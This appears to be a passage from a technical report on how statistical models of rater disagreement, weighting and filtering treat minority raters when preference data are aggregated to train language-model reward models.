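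A model that allows some pairs to be harder than others makes a different mistake, treating the contested pairs as hard and the three raters as unskilled. In this model, the log-odds of a correct choice are the rater's ability minus the pair's difficulty, and the majority's choice again counts as correct. The best fit gives the seven an ability of 2.6 and the three an ability of 0, with a difficulty of −1 for plain pairs and +1 for contested ones. It predicts that the three will choose correctly on 73% of plain pairs and 27% of contested ones, but the real figures are 90% and 10%. Because the model predicts that they will usually be wrong on contested pairs, it counts their votes for the long answer as evidence for the short one.

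A Rasch model at least shows that something is wrong. A rater's severity cancels out when they compare two answers, so the model predicts that every rater will pick the short answer 66% of the time. The three raters have an infit of 1.57 and an outfit of 1.40, compared with 0.76 and 0.83 for the seven. The conventional upper limit is 1.5, so the three are misfitting by infit but not by outfit. Their votes still count in full unless the developer removes them.

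The model with one quality slope per rater gives the seven raters a slope of 1 and the other three a slope of 0. The three get 0 because a positive slope would fit their choices on the plain pairs, a negative slope would fit their choices on the contested pairs, and the two cancel. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, tested a model of this kind on simulated raters. A rater who consistently preferred the worse option got a negative slope, which let the model use that rater's votes in reverse. A rater who reversed only some choices, at random, got a slope near zero. The three raters here disagree with the majority only where length is at stake, but a single slope cannot distinguish that pattern from random reversals.

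### Models with room for two tastes

One way to keep both tastes is to give each group its own correct answers. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends an earlier model, MACE, which assumes one correct label per item and estimates how often each rater answers carelessly. NUTMEG assumes one correct label per item for each group. Given each rater's group, it estimates that all ten raters are careful 80% of the time, because a rater who is careful 80% of the time and flips a coin otherwise is right 90% of the time. MACE would estimate that the three are never careful.

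For ratings, *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) describes a model that combines group views with individual habits. After converting a rating to the logit scale, it assumes

rating = a_i × (the group's view of the item + error) + b_i,

where a_i and b_i are rater i's slope and offset. The error is smaller for more competent raters and larger for more difficult items. The model can therefore treat a harsh marker as harsh without assuming that everyone shares one view of the items. It estimates the number of groups from the data, as the model of racism ratings by Cucco and colleagues does.

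The alternative model gives each rater a slope on answer length. If the two answers in a contested pair differ by one unit of length, slopes of −2.2 for the seven raters and +2.2 for the other three reproduce every count in the first table. A group model can be fitted without explaining why the groups differ, but the slopes on length also predict each rater's choice in a new pair.

#### Three ways to get one number

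The developer still has to train one reward model, which needs one preference for each contested pair. The fitted slopes allow at least three.

| Method | Probability of the short answer |
|---|---|
| Remove the length slopes | 50% |
| Give everyone the average slope | 71% |
| Average the ten raters' probabilities | 66% |

Removing the slopes treats every preference about length as a bias. Averaging them gives 0.7 × (−2.2) + 0.3 × 2.2 = −0.88, a mild preference for short answers that no rater in the pool has. Averaging the probabilities gives the share of choices that went to the short answer.

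The third method gives the same 66% as the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which needs no rater identities. The rater model would make a difference if the three raters had judged more than their share of the contested pairs. The raw votes would then overstate the preference for long answers, and the developer could correct this by averaging the fitted probabilities, weighted by the correct shares.

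The 50% figure assumes that the contested answers are equally good, which the choices cannot show. A model that forces the length slopes to average zero would fit the same choices with slopes of −1.3 for the seven and +3.1 for the three, and would count the remaining 0.88 as extra quality in the short answer. Removing the slopes would then give 71%. To get 50%, the developer needs an anchor, such as expert judgements that the answers are equally good.

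### Sparse raters, even splits and more contested pairs

Real raters often judge few contested pairs. Suppose one of the three raters judges all ten plain pairs but only two contested ones. This rater will most likely pick the long answer both times, with a probability of 81%. Nine of the rater's 12 choices then count as correct under the Dawid-Skene model, so the estimated accuracy is 0.75 and the rater's votes get half the weight of a majority rater's. A careless rater who gets a quarter of all pairs wrong would receive the same estimate.

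Partial pooling helps the length model when there is so little data, but the result depends on the assumed distribution of tastes. With a normal distribution that has the pool's mean and spread, the rater's estimated slope is about +1.1, which implies a 75% chance of picking a long answer when the real chance is 90%. With two distinct groups, the odds that the rater belongs to the smaller one start at 3 to 7. Each choice of a long answer multiplies those odds by nine, so the rater's two long choices raise them to about 35 to 1. If the rater had picked one long answer and one short one, the choices would have cancelled out and left the odds at 3 to 7.

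Huang and colleagues applied the Dawid-Skene model to MultiPref and found that most raters had reliability scores between 0.5 and 0.8, but a few scored below 0.4. They traced the low scores mainly to raters who had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. A developer who removed low-scoring raters would therefore partly be removing people for having labelled few pairs.

#### Five against five

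If the pool splits evenly, the contested votes are tied on average, and a small chance difference can determine which answers the Dawid-Skene model labels correct. Suppose the first guess gives the short answers a 0.55 probability of being correct. The model then estimates an accuracy of 0.72 for the raters who prefer short answers and 0.68 for those who prefer long ones, so it gives the first group's votes more weight in the next round. With average votes on each pair, the probability for the short answers rises to 0.68 after one round, 0.94 after two and 0.999 after three. A first guess of 0.45 would have led to the same probabilities for the long answers.

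Hosseini and colleagues found a similar threshold for the model with one slope per rater. They tried every mixture of ten reliable, random and opposed raters. When reliable raters outnumbered opposed ones, the best version of their method recovered the right direction about 99% of the time. At a tie it did little better than chance, and when opposed raters were in the majority it learned the opposite direction. The simulations had a true reward, so the opposed raters were wrong. If the raters had instead differed in taste, the same procedure would count the smaller group's votes backwards.

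The Rasch model detects nothing in the even split. It predicts a 50% chance of either answer on every contested pair, and all ten raters have fit statistics of exactly 1. The length model still estimates slopes of −2.2 and +2.2. Its three methods of getting one number now all give 50%, so the developer no longer has to choose between them.

#### When most pairs are contested

The share of contested pairs matters as well as the size of the group. If 15 of the 20 pairs were contested, the original three raters would agree with the majority on only six pairs. Their Dawid-Skene accuracy would be 0.3, which gives their votes a negative weight. Each vote they cast for a long answer would then raise the probability the model assigns to the short one.

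Han and colleagues rule out negative weights in their model of crowdsourced labels. Doing the same here would stop the reversal, but the three raters would still have no influence. Han and colleagues also advise against this rule when a pool contains both cooperative and adversarial raters. A minority with different tastes can look adversarial.

### Published comparisons

When each item has a correct answer, the choice of model matters little. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) compared item response models with Dawid-Skene, MACE, majority vote and other methods on six datasets, including animal photographs and music clips. Item response models gave the best labels on four of the six, but by small margins. The Dawid-Skene model did well on photographs of species that look alike, where it helps to know which ones each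 rater confuses. All six datasets have an answer key, so the comparison cannot test how the methods treat a minority that is not mistaken. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that the models' ability estimates may be biased against raters with valid but unusual views.

#### Simulated minorities

Ivey and colleagues tested that case by simulating 150 raters, 80% in one group and 20% in another, who gave 500 items five labels each. The groups held opposite opinions on a chosen share of the items. As that share grew, majority vote, Dawid-Skene, MACE and two other standard methods still recovered the majority's opinions but lost more of the minority's. NUTMEG recovered most of both. Its accuracy for the minority fell by an average of about four points when the rate of careless answers rose from zero to 25%.

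Its estimates of how careful each rater was also correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. Ivey and colleagues report that these correlations did not differ significantly between the two groups. MACE could still have treated the groups unequally, because marking down every minority rater by the same amount would not change the correlation within that group.

The simulation favours NUTMEG because the raters behaved as the model assumes. Each belonged to a known group, and everyone in a group held the same opinion. Even so, NUTMEG needed many labels to represent a small group. In a second simulation, the groups disagreed on 20% of items, so a method that always returned the majority's label would have been right about the minority 80% of the time. When the minority made up 30% of raters, NUTMEG was right about the minority 92% of the time with five labels per item.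 With a 10% minority, it would have needed more than 15 labels per item. The main obstacle is that, with five raters drawn at random per item, a 10% minority has no member on 59% of items.

#### Real ratings

Ivey and colleagues tested the methods on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, grouping raters by gender, age, race or education. They trained classifiers on the labels from each method and measured how well the classifiers predicted the spread of labels from new raters in each group. NUTMEG did better than majority vote, MACE and training on every rater's labels for politeness, but no method was significantly better for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues suggest that opinions about offensiveness did not vary systematically between those groups. Demographic groups may be just as unhelpful for preference data, since demographic traits explained very little of the variation between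 raters in PRISM.

Modelling each rater separately does not help if the last step averages their outputs. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied about 20,000 social media posts, each labelled by three raters as hateful, offensive or normal. They trained one classifier on majority labels, one on the proportions of votes, and one with a separate output for each of 106 raters. To make predictions with the third, they averaged its outputs.

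| Training labels | Accuracy where raters agreed | Accuracy where they disagreed | Matches a minority rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 29.1% |
| Proportions of votes | 80.2% | 57.7% | 30.8% |
| Separate outputs, averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 30.7% |

The last column covers only the posts on which raters disagreed. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the separate outputs can erase minority views that those outputs have learned. The same happens with the ten raters, whose average of 66% still makes the short answer win every contested pair. The average does preserve some doubt. On posts where the raters had split between hateful and offensive, the classifier with separate outputs had an average confidence of 0.50 in its wrong predictions, compared with 0.71 for the one trained on majority labels. But accuracy is a poor test of whether a classifier keeps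 minority views if the majority's label counts as the right answer.

The closest comparison for language-model preferences is by Huang and colleagues. They trained models on MultiPref with either an unweighted vote or their full method, which combines Dawid-Skene labels with extra weight for agreement. With Llama-3-8B and direct preference optimisation, the full method raised the win rate against a reference model from 43.7% to 46.6% on the Arena-Hard benchmark. They got about half of that gain by keeping the unweighted vote and dropping the pairs on which raters had felt least confident. With Qwen2.5-7B, the full method lowered the win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%.

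The Dawid-Skene labels also changed which pairs were used for training. Unweighted voting labeled 12% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 29% under the Dawid-Skene model. Huang and colleagues dropped ties in both cases, so their method discarded about 1,750 more pairs. They regard these pairs as ambiguous and noisy. Some may have contained two equally good answers, while others may have been contested, like the ten raters' pairs. The benchmarks they used do not measure whether a minority's preferences survived.

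### What each model assumes and does

The last column describes the original example, with seven raters against three.

| Model | Assumes | Needs | Estimates | Effect on the three raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | All raters are alike | Choices only | One reward per answer | Their votes count equally but are outnumbered |
| Offsets (house effects) | Raters differ by a constant | Scores, rater identities, and overlap or a reward model | An offset per rater | None, since offsets cancel in choices |
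| Dawid-Skene | Each pair has one true label | Several votes per pair | An accuracy per rater and a label per pair | Accuracy of 0.5 and no influence on any pair |
| Ability and difficulty | One true label, and some pairs are harder | More votes per pair than Dawid-Skene | Ability, difficulty and labels | They look unskilled, and their contested votes count in reverse |
| Rasch | All raters order the answers alike | Overlap between raters | Quality, severity and fit | Flagged by infit, but with full weight until someone removes them |
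| Quality slope | Raters differ in how strongly they respond to one shared quality | Many choices per rater, and overlap or a reward model | A slope per rater | Slope of zero and no influence |
| Length slope | Raters differ in their response to a named feature | Many contested pairs per rater, and an anchor if the slopes are to be removed | A length slope per rater | Taste recovered, but its influence depends on the developer |
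| Separate groups | Members of a group share one view | Known groups or many judgements per rater, and enough votes from each group | A label or score per group, and each rater's competence | Rated as careful as the seven, with their own labels |

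## When a rater effect is a bias and when it is a view

Suppose one rater reliably scores medical answers 15 points lower than everyone else does. The rater has understood the instructions, reads every answer to the end and gives the same scores when the items are repeated. The developer still has to decide whether to add the 15 points back. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. The effect is systematic, so collecting more of the rater's scores will not average it out.
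2. The effect is no part of the target.
3. Removing the effect leaves the target intact.

All three usually hold for a polling firm, whose house effect comes from its procedures and not from its respondents' opinions.

The statistical models test only whether a rater's effect is systematic. Removing the effect can remove part of the target too, even when most of the effect is irrelevant. If a rater's dislike of long answers is mostly habit but partly opinion, subtracting the whole effect removes the opinion as well. Discarding or down-weighting the rater does more damage, because it also affects judgements that have nothing to do with length. In the ten-rater example, the Dawid-Skene model gave no weight to the three dissenters, even on pairs where they were as accurate as everyone else.

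Whether a rater effect is part of what we want to measure depends on what the raters are there to do, and we can't determine that from the ratings, however many we collect.

### Three roles for raters

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. In the first, which he calls extension, raters stand in for the developer on cases it has no time to judge. The developer can overrule them, and a lasting departure from its view is by definition an error. His main example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues trained at OpenAI. They wrote, "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". When hiring raters, they used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cut-off. The screening makes sense for this role, because an applicant who often disagrees with the researchers would be bad at the job.

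Raters can instead supply evidence, which gives the developer a reason to change its mind. When the evidence concerns a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, a rater effect is a bias if it makes the rater less accurate. When it concerns a community's opinion, such as whether people find a word offensive, differences between raters are part of what the developer wants to know, and the developer mainly needs to correct for an unrepresentative mix of people. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 work on RLHF under evidence, because the researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter raters by agreement.

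Finally, raters can have the authority to decide how the system should behave. Their judgements then count because of whom the raters represent, whether or not the judgements are correct. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature" and argues that it must be a random or representative sample, and that the developer must agree to be bound by its decisions. The developer may still correct accidental errors, such as a click on the wrong button, but may not remove a view because it thinks the view is mistaken.

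A developer who uses a panel of raters to estimate public opinion should believe a large survey that contradicts the panel, because the survey is better evidence. If the developer has instead given the panel authority, the developer should follow the panel even when the survey disagrees.

Coyne argues that extension and authority cannot be combined, because choosing raters for their agreement with the developer destroys the independence that authority requires. Unclear instructions can mix the roles by accident. OpenAI asked raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whose standard to apply. One rater might apply company policy, another their own standard, and a third their guess at the public's. They would then differ in severity even if they agreed about every answer, and rewording the question would fix this better than any statistical correction.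 A developer could ask "Which answer best fits company policy?" to get extension, "Would most people find this offensive?" to get evidence, or "Should the system be able to produce this?" to get a decision.

### Five hard cases

The table shows how to treat a rater effect under each target. The last column applies whether raters are evidence of a population's opinion or have authority to decide for it.

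| Rater effect | Developer's intention | Fact | Population's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste for long answers | Remove, unless the developer shares it | Remove | Keep, in proportion to how many people share it |
| Outsiders find a dialect toxic | Remove, unless the policy is to penalise the dialect | Remove | Keep if the population is everyone, remove if it is the dialect's speakers |
| Religious minority finds a joke offensive | Follow the policy | Keep, as the best evidence of whether the joke offends them | Keep, in proportion |
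| Lone expert is right | Keep, if the developer wants accuracy | Keep, with extra weight | Count as one person |
| Strictness about medical risk | Remove what exceeds the policy | Remove mistakes about how likely harm is | Keep the view of how much risk is acceptable |

#### A taste for long answers

Coyne leaves most questions of style to the developer, since no fact settles them and the developer has a stake in how its product writes. A developer who wants short answers can correct the ratings for a rater's preference for long ones. The developer should also make this correction when raters are judging accuracy, once a test with padded answers has shown that the preference is not for extra information.

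If the target is what users want, a rater's taste is part of that target. Even an accurate average of tastes will serve many users badly. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that the same user can be in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style. If 70% of users share the majority's taste on each of these, and the three tastes are independent, only about 34% of users will be in the majority on all three.

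#### A dialect that outsiders judge toxic

Suppose raters who do not speak African American English give comments in that dialect higher toxicity scores than its speakers do. If "toxic" means that a comment insults or threatens someone, the non-speakers are misreading the words, and the speakers' scores are better evidence. But if most of the raters are non-speakers, a house-effect model will use their scores as the standard and estimate that the speakers are too lenient. Correcting for this supposed leniency would make the scores worse.

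Matched texts can serve as an anchor. If a researcher writes the same message in two dialects, the message cannot explain a difference in score. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) applied this test to reward models and found cases where a model changed its choice between two answers when the text was in African American English. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) found that reward models scored isolated words from the dialect higher than words found only in standard American English, but penalised full passages in the dialect by an amount that varied with the task and the model.

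Raters may not be the main cause. *Rejected Dialects* reports that the dialect is rare in preference data, so reward models have had few examples to learn from. Yang also found that language models process the two dialects differently before any training on human feedback, and correcting the raters would not remove that difference.

Correction is harder to justify when the target is the general population's opinion. If most people find the dialect toxic, an accurate estimate of that opinion has to include their reaction. The remedy is to choose a different target, such as what the dialect's speakers consider toxic. Calling the reaction a statistical error would hide that choice.

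#### A joke about a religious minority

Coyne treats offensiveness as a question about a community's standards. If 5% of the population would take offence at a joke about a religion, the correct estimate is 5%, but a majority vote would just label the joke inoffensive. Whether the joke offends members of that religion is a separate factual question, and their own ratings are the best evidence because everyone else is guessing. A developer whose policy permits jokes about religion can overrule those ratings, but should not then describe the result as the public's standard.

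Muhumuza and colleagues tested whether carelessness explains why some raters take offence when others do not. They studied posts that some raters had labelled hateful and others merely offensive. Raters had also highlighted the words that justified their labels. For each pair of raters who chose different labels, the researchers divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. This overlap was at least 0.3 for 73% of the pairs, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. They conclude that the raters had mostly noticed the same things but had different thresholds for calling a post hateful.

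The overlap is good evidence that these raters were not clicking at random, but weaker evidence that they read carefully, since someone skimming would also notice a slur. The researchers had no information about the raters' backgrounds, so they also could not tell whether the different thresholds were cultural or personal.

They recommend that members of a community rate content aimed at that community. They also call for proper pay, content warnings, mental-health support and the freedom to decline, because the work would repeatedly expose raters to abuse of their own group.

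#### An expert against the majority

Suppose a pharmacist rejects an answer about a drug dose that every other rater accepts. If the pharmacist is right, that disagreement is the most valuable information in the data. A vote from a pharmacist with an accuracy of 0.95 multiplies the odds that their verdict is correct by 19, while a vote from a rater with an accuracy of 0.6 multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The pharmacist should therefore outweigh up to seven such raters, even if those raters' errors are independent. But a model that learns accuracy from agreement will underrate the pharmacist on any subject where the others share a misconception. To find out whom to trust, the developer needs to test raters on questions with known answers or check their professional credentials.

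Public belief about the dose would be a strange target for a medical assistant, because the pharmacist's answer would get no more weight than anyone else's.

A dissenter and the majority can also both be right. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts, mostly about contested social questions. For each prompt, three of them marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. For 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three people accepted more than one answer, so picking a single winner would have discarded an answer that most of them accepted.

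Chua and colleagues attribute this to different cultural and historical ways of reading a question, but the figure alone is not evidence of that. The participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one answer with majority support.

#### Strictness about medical risk

The rater who takes 15 points off medical answers may think harm is more likely than other raters do, or may agree with them about the odds but be less willing to accept the risk. For example, one rater may give a low score to an answer that leaves out a drug warning because they think the drug causes a serious reaction in 5% of patients, when the true figure is 1%. Another may know the figure is 1% and give the same low score because they consider that too high to leave out the warning.

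The mistaken 5% is a factual error that medical records could correct. The other rater has made no factual error. A developer applying its own policy may set the acceptable level of risk and remove any strictness beyond it, but a developer who wants the public's view has to keep that rater's judgement. Coyne recommends collecting separate feedback on questions that call for different roles. The developer could ask raters how likely harm is and, separately, how much risk would justify a warning, so that it could correct the first answer without changing the second.

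### How corrections can harm minority raters

#### Shrinkage

Raj reports that PEBS improved predictions for 71.9% of raters and worsened them for 28.1%. The raters with worse predictions need not belong to a minority in any other sense, because each rater had few held-out scores and chance alone will have made some predictions worse.

Partial pooling predictably makes unusual raters who give few ratings look closer to the average than they are. With Raj's estimates for PRISM, a rater with six scores gets a weight of 0.56, while one with 144 scores gets 0.97. If both have a true offset of −30, their estimated offsets will average about −17 and −29.

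Shrinkage harms the rater if the developer uses the estimate to predict what the rater thinks, because the prediction will understate an unusual view. If the developer instead subtracts the estimate as a bias, the correction removes only 17 of the 30 points and leaves part of the view in place.

Raj warns that under-represented groups will lose most from shrinkage if their members tend to give few ratings, and recommends checking the effect on minority raters. But in PRISM, demographic traits explained very little of the differences between raters, so a check that compared only demographic groups could miss the people affected.

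Raj also attributes most of the variation in PRISM slopes to differences in values, because the variation is far larger than rating noise would produce. This supports the claim that the effect is systematic, but it doesn't establish that values are the cause, since a lasting habit of using the ends of the scale would also produce stable differences in slope. If Raj is right about the cause, a developer who wants raters' opinions should not remove those differences.

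#### Voting

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) measures how well majority labels matched each rater's own labels, using kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement. When raters labelled whether a text expressed disgust, 27 of 82 had a kappa below 0.3. In a sentiment dataset, the average kappa was 0.42 for White raters and 0.37 for Black raters. This difference was statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. Differences by gender and politics were not significant. Majority labels therefore matched many raters' own labels poorly, but race explained little about which raters these were.

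In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied the effect in trained language models. They collected ratings of 1,761 answers on gender-related topics from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, combining them in different ways, and measured how much less toxic the models' output became.

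| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separate | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | 0.039 |

The bottom row partly reflects a shortage of data, because raters agreed fully on only about 15% of answers. Comparing the average with the majority vote is fairer, since both produce at most one label per answer, and the average did clearly better. A lone rater who finds an answer very toxic affects the average but not the majority vote. However, a method can greatly reduce toxicity without accurately representing what raters thought. A developer whose raters were mostly untroubled by the answers might consider the smaller reduction more accurate.

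Ali and colleagues also found that the choice of raters affects the model. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on men's ratings produced slightly more toxic output than models trained on women's. Treating the gap between men's and women's ratings as a rater effect and removing it would therefore change how the model behaves.

#### Filtering

Developers often look for careless raters by measuring agreement. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues tested this in *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), using two datasets in which earlier checks had identified the spammers, people who answer without doing the task. Spammers made up 15% of the 123 raters in DICES and 19% of 207 crowdworkers who answered a survey about their work. The researchers ranked raters with three common methods, including MACE and average agreement with other raters, and removed the lowest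 scorers.

On the survey, every method removed at least as many genuine raters as spammers at every cut-off, so none classified people more accurately than removing nobody. On DICES, two of the methods helped, but they worked best when they removed only the lowest 2–4% of raters. Removing more than about 5% moved the average answers in both datasets away from those of the genuine raters.

The methods failed partly because they assume that spammers answer at random. Most of the real spammers answered much like other raters, and the rest tended to repeat the same answer. If most conversations are safe, someone who always clicks "safe" will agree with the majority most of the time, perhaps more often than a careful rater with unusual views. The evidence comes from only two datasets, but Fleisig and colleagues looked at 22 and found no others that included both the spammers' answers and several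 raters per question.

A developer may not notice the damage, because removing dissenters raises the usual measures of agreement. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that these measures therefore give developers an incentive to remove people who disagree, and that they make the resulting consensus look like good data.

Filtering by consistency avoids comparing raters with each other, but it can still favour one side. In the PluriHarms analysis in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, filtering moved the result towards "harmful". Demographic and political traits barely predicted which raters were inconsistent, so a filter could remove many of the more permissive raters without changing the pool's demographic balance, and a demographic audit would not detect the removal.

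### The case for correcting anyway

Leaving the data uncorrected also favours some raters over others. PRISM raters gave between 6 and 144 scores each, so in a simple pooled average the most active rater counts 24 times as much as the least active. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) warns that feedback can also reflect a narrow, self-selected group, though it adds that demographic quotas are only a rough proxy for people's values. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that no way of combining different preferences is neutral. It draws on Arrow's theorem about voting systems, but concedes that the theorem's conditions do not strictly apply to reward models. Even without the theorem, leaving the 24-fold difference in place is a decision about whose views count.

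Careless raters can also obscure a real minority. Suppose 15% of raters click at random when asked whether a joke is offensive. If nobody else is offended, 7.5% of the answers will still be "yes". If 10% of the careful raters are offended, 16% of the answers will be "yes", and nearly half of those will come from careless raters. If the careless raters always click "no" instead, only 8.5% of the answers will be "yes". Keeping every rating gives an inaccurate picture of the minority in both cases.

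Some ratings express no view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* cites a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. If the developer can identify such answers, removing them doesn't exclude anyone's view.

Strategic raters are more dangerous. If 5% of raters want to push a model in one direction and each gives ten times as many judgements as anyone else, they supply about a third of the data. A limit on judgements per person would reduce their share to 5% without anyone having to decide whether their view is legitimate.

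These are good reasons to correct the data, but not to treat disagreement as proof of a bad rater. Fleisig and colleagues recommend also using evidence such as time spent on the task and answers to unambiguous test questions. When the evidence is unclear, there is a case for removing too few raters rather than too many. A developer who knows roughly how many people click at random can correct for them, as in the example of the joke, but cannot recover the opinions of people whose ratings were thrown away. This does not work for strategic raters, who all push in the same direction and can look exactly like a sincere minority.

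## Weighting raters and keeping disagreement in the reward

Even if a developer keeps every sincere rater, the pool may not resemble the people who will use the model. Pollsters treat this problem separately from house effects. A firm that reaches too many graduates gives each graduate less weight before it publishes, and an aggregator then estimates how far the firm's methods still shift its results. House-effect models for raters cover only the second step. If 70% of the raters are under 40, correcting every rater's offset still leaves a pool that is 70% under 40.

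### Multilevel regression and post-stratification

Post-stratification reweights the estimates for different groups so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. Pollsters often combine it with a hierarchical model, as Gelman and Little did in 1997. Park, Gelman and Bafumi used the combination in 2004 to estimate opinion in individual US states from national polls. Applied to raters, it has four steps:

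1. Choose characteristics, such as age and education, that the developer knows for each rater and for the population. Each combination, such as graduates under 40, is a cell.
2. Fit a hierarchical model that predicts raters' choices from these characteristics.
3. Use the model to estimate the preference in every cell, including cells with few raters or none.
4. Average the estimates, weighting each cell by its share of the population.

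Suppose 100 raters compare a short answer with a long one, and age is the only characteristic.

| Age | Share of raters | Share of population | Picks the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| 40 and over | 30% | 50% | 20% |

among raters: 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 20% = 55%

in the population: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%

The short answer wins among the raters but loses in the population, and its lead in reward changes from +0.2 to −0.2. The developer can get this result in training by giving each older rater's choice a weight of 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, and each younger rater's a weight of 0.71. Unequal weights make the estimate noisier, so these 100 raters give about the same precision as 84 equally weighted ones.

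Partial pooling can undo the weighting. With 30 older raters, the model's estimate for them would stay close to 20%. With only three, it might move halfway to the overall figure of 55%, or about 38%. The weighted average would then be 54%, so the short answer would win again.

### HUMAINE

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) applied post-stratification to a ranking of 28 language models. For their project, HUMAINE, they recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, the crowdwork site where all three researchers work. They filled quotas for 22 overlapping groups, each defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. Each participant picked a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, and then chose a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four narrower criteria.

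The analysis extends the Bradley-Terry model to allow ties. For a given rater, model 1's advantage over model 2 is

η = (skill_1 − skill_2) + (adjustment_1 − adjustment_2)/√3,

where a model's adjustment is the sum of separate terms for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss are in the ratio e^η : ν : e^−η, so a larger ν means more ties. Partial pooling shrinks the age terms towards zero if age groups barely differ, and does the same for ethnicity and politics. To get a score for the population, the researchers add the average of each model's adjustments, weighted by census shares, to its skill.

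This method assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add together, so that being over 55 shifts a preference by the same amount whatever the person's ethnicity. It also averages skills instead of choices, which gives a slightly different answer. In the two-group example, averaging the log-odds would put support for the short answer at 43%, not 45%.

Age made the largest difference. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because many lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, but chance should affect the ethnic and political groups about as much.

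Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model, and also led among older people in both countries. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, an earlier summary covering 27 models, concluded that the differences between groups were too small to fundamentally change the top of the ranking.

### Safety ratings in DICES

In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) modelled how demographic effects combine. They analysed the 350 fully crossed DICES conversations and 990 others. In all of them, people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Removing 31 unreliable raters left about 101,000 judgements of "safe", "unsure" or "unsafe" from 252 people in the United States and India. Their Bayesian multilevel model gave every rater and every conversation its own constant. It also included race, gender, age, education and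 the phase of data collection, and let the effect of race vary with the other four.

Race and gender had no clear effect separately, but they did in combination. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to flag a conversation, and East Asian women were less likely. A model that only added an effect for race to an effect for gender would not capture this. Age also had an effect, though the paper contradicts itself on whether older raters flagged more conversations or fewer.

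The characteristics and the collection phase together explained 28–30% of the variation in ratings, while the full model, which added constants for raters and conversations, explained 60%. The phase had the largest effect, partly because the last phase used different conversations. Demographics alone therefore probably explained much less than 28%.

Some groups were very small. The model estimated that an Indigenous rater's chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for a benign conversation to 53% for an extreme one. The increase for White raters was only 11 points. But only ten raters were Indigenous, and post-stratification would use those ten to represent everyone in their group.

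Weighting by population can also reduce the influence of the people who know most about a harm. In one conversation, a user set off to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% judged the reply unsafe, as did 36% of the 25 White raters, or about 52% of the two groups together. If the ratings were weighted to match a population with nine White people for every Black person, the figure would fall to 39%, and the majority would no longer judge the reply unsafe. Whether the weighted result is better depends on what the reward is meant to measure.

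### Differences within groups

With two groups, weighting changes an estimate by

(share of raters − share of population) × (gap between the groups).

In the age example, this is 0.2 × 50 points, or 10 points. If the age groups differed by only 4 points, weighting would change the result by less than one point. Demographic weights would therefore change offsets little in PRISM, where demographic traits explain very little of the variation.

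Weighting has a more serious problem when people who take rating work differ from others of the same age and education. If 60% of crowdworkers in every age group prefer short answers, but only 40% of the population does, weighting by age still gives an estimate of 60%. HUMAINE has the same weakness, because all its participants came from Prolific.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much knowing people's demographic groups helps predict their individual labels. They trained a model on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people, with a separate output for each person, then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. The model predicted labels no better with these groups than when people were assigned to groups at random. For women, its accuracy score was 62.3 with the real groups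 and 62.4 with the random ones.

Weighting can still be useful despite this result. The model had already learned from about 22 labels per person, so group averages were less useful to it. Weighting requires those averages to be accurate, even if they predict individuals badly. Some datasets also have stronger group patterns. In a preliminary analysis in *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), raters agreed little overall, but many demographic groups agreed internally and differed from the majority.

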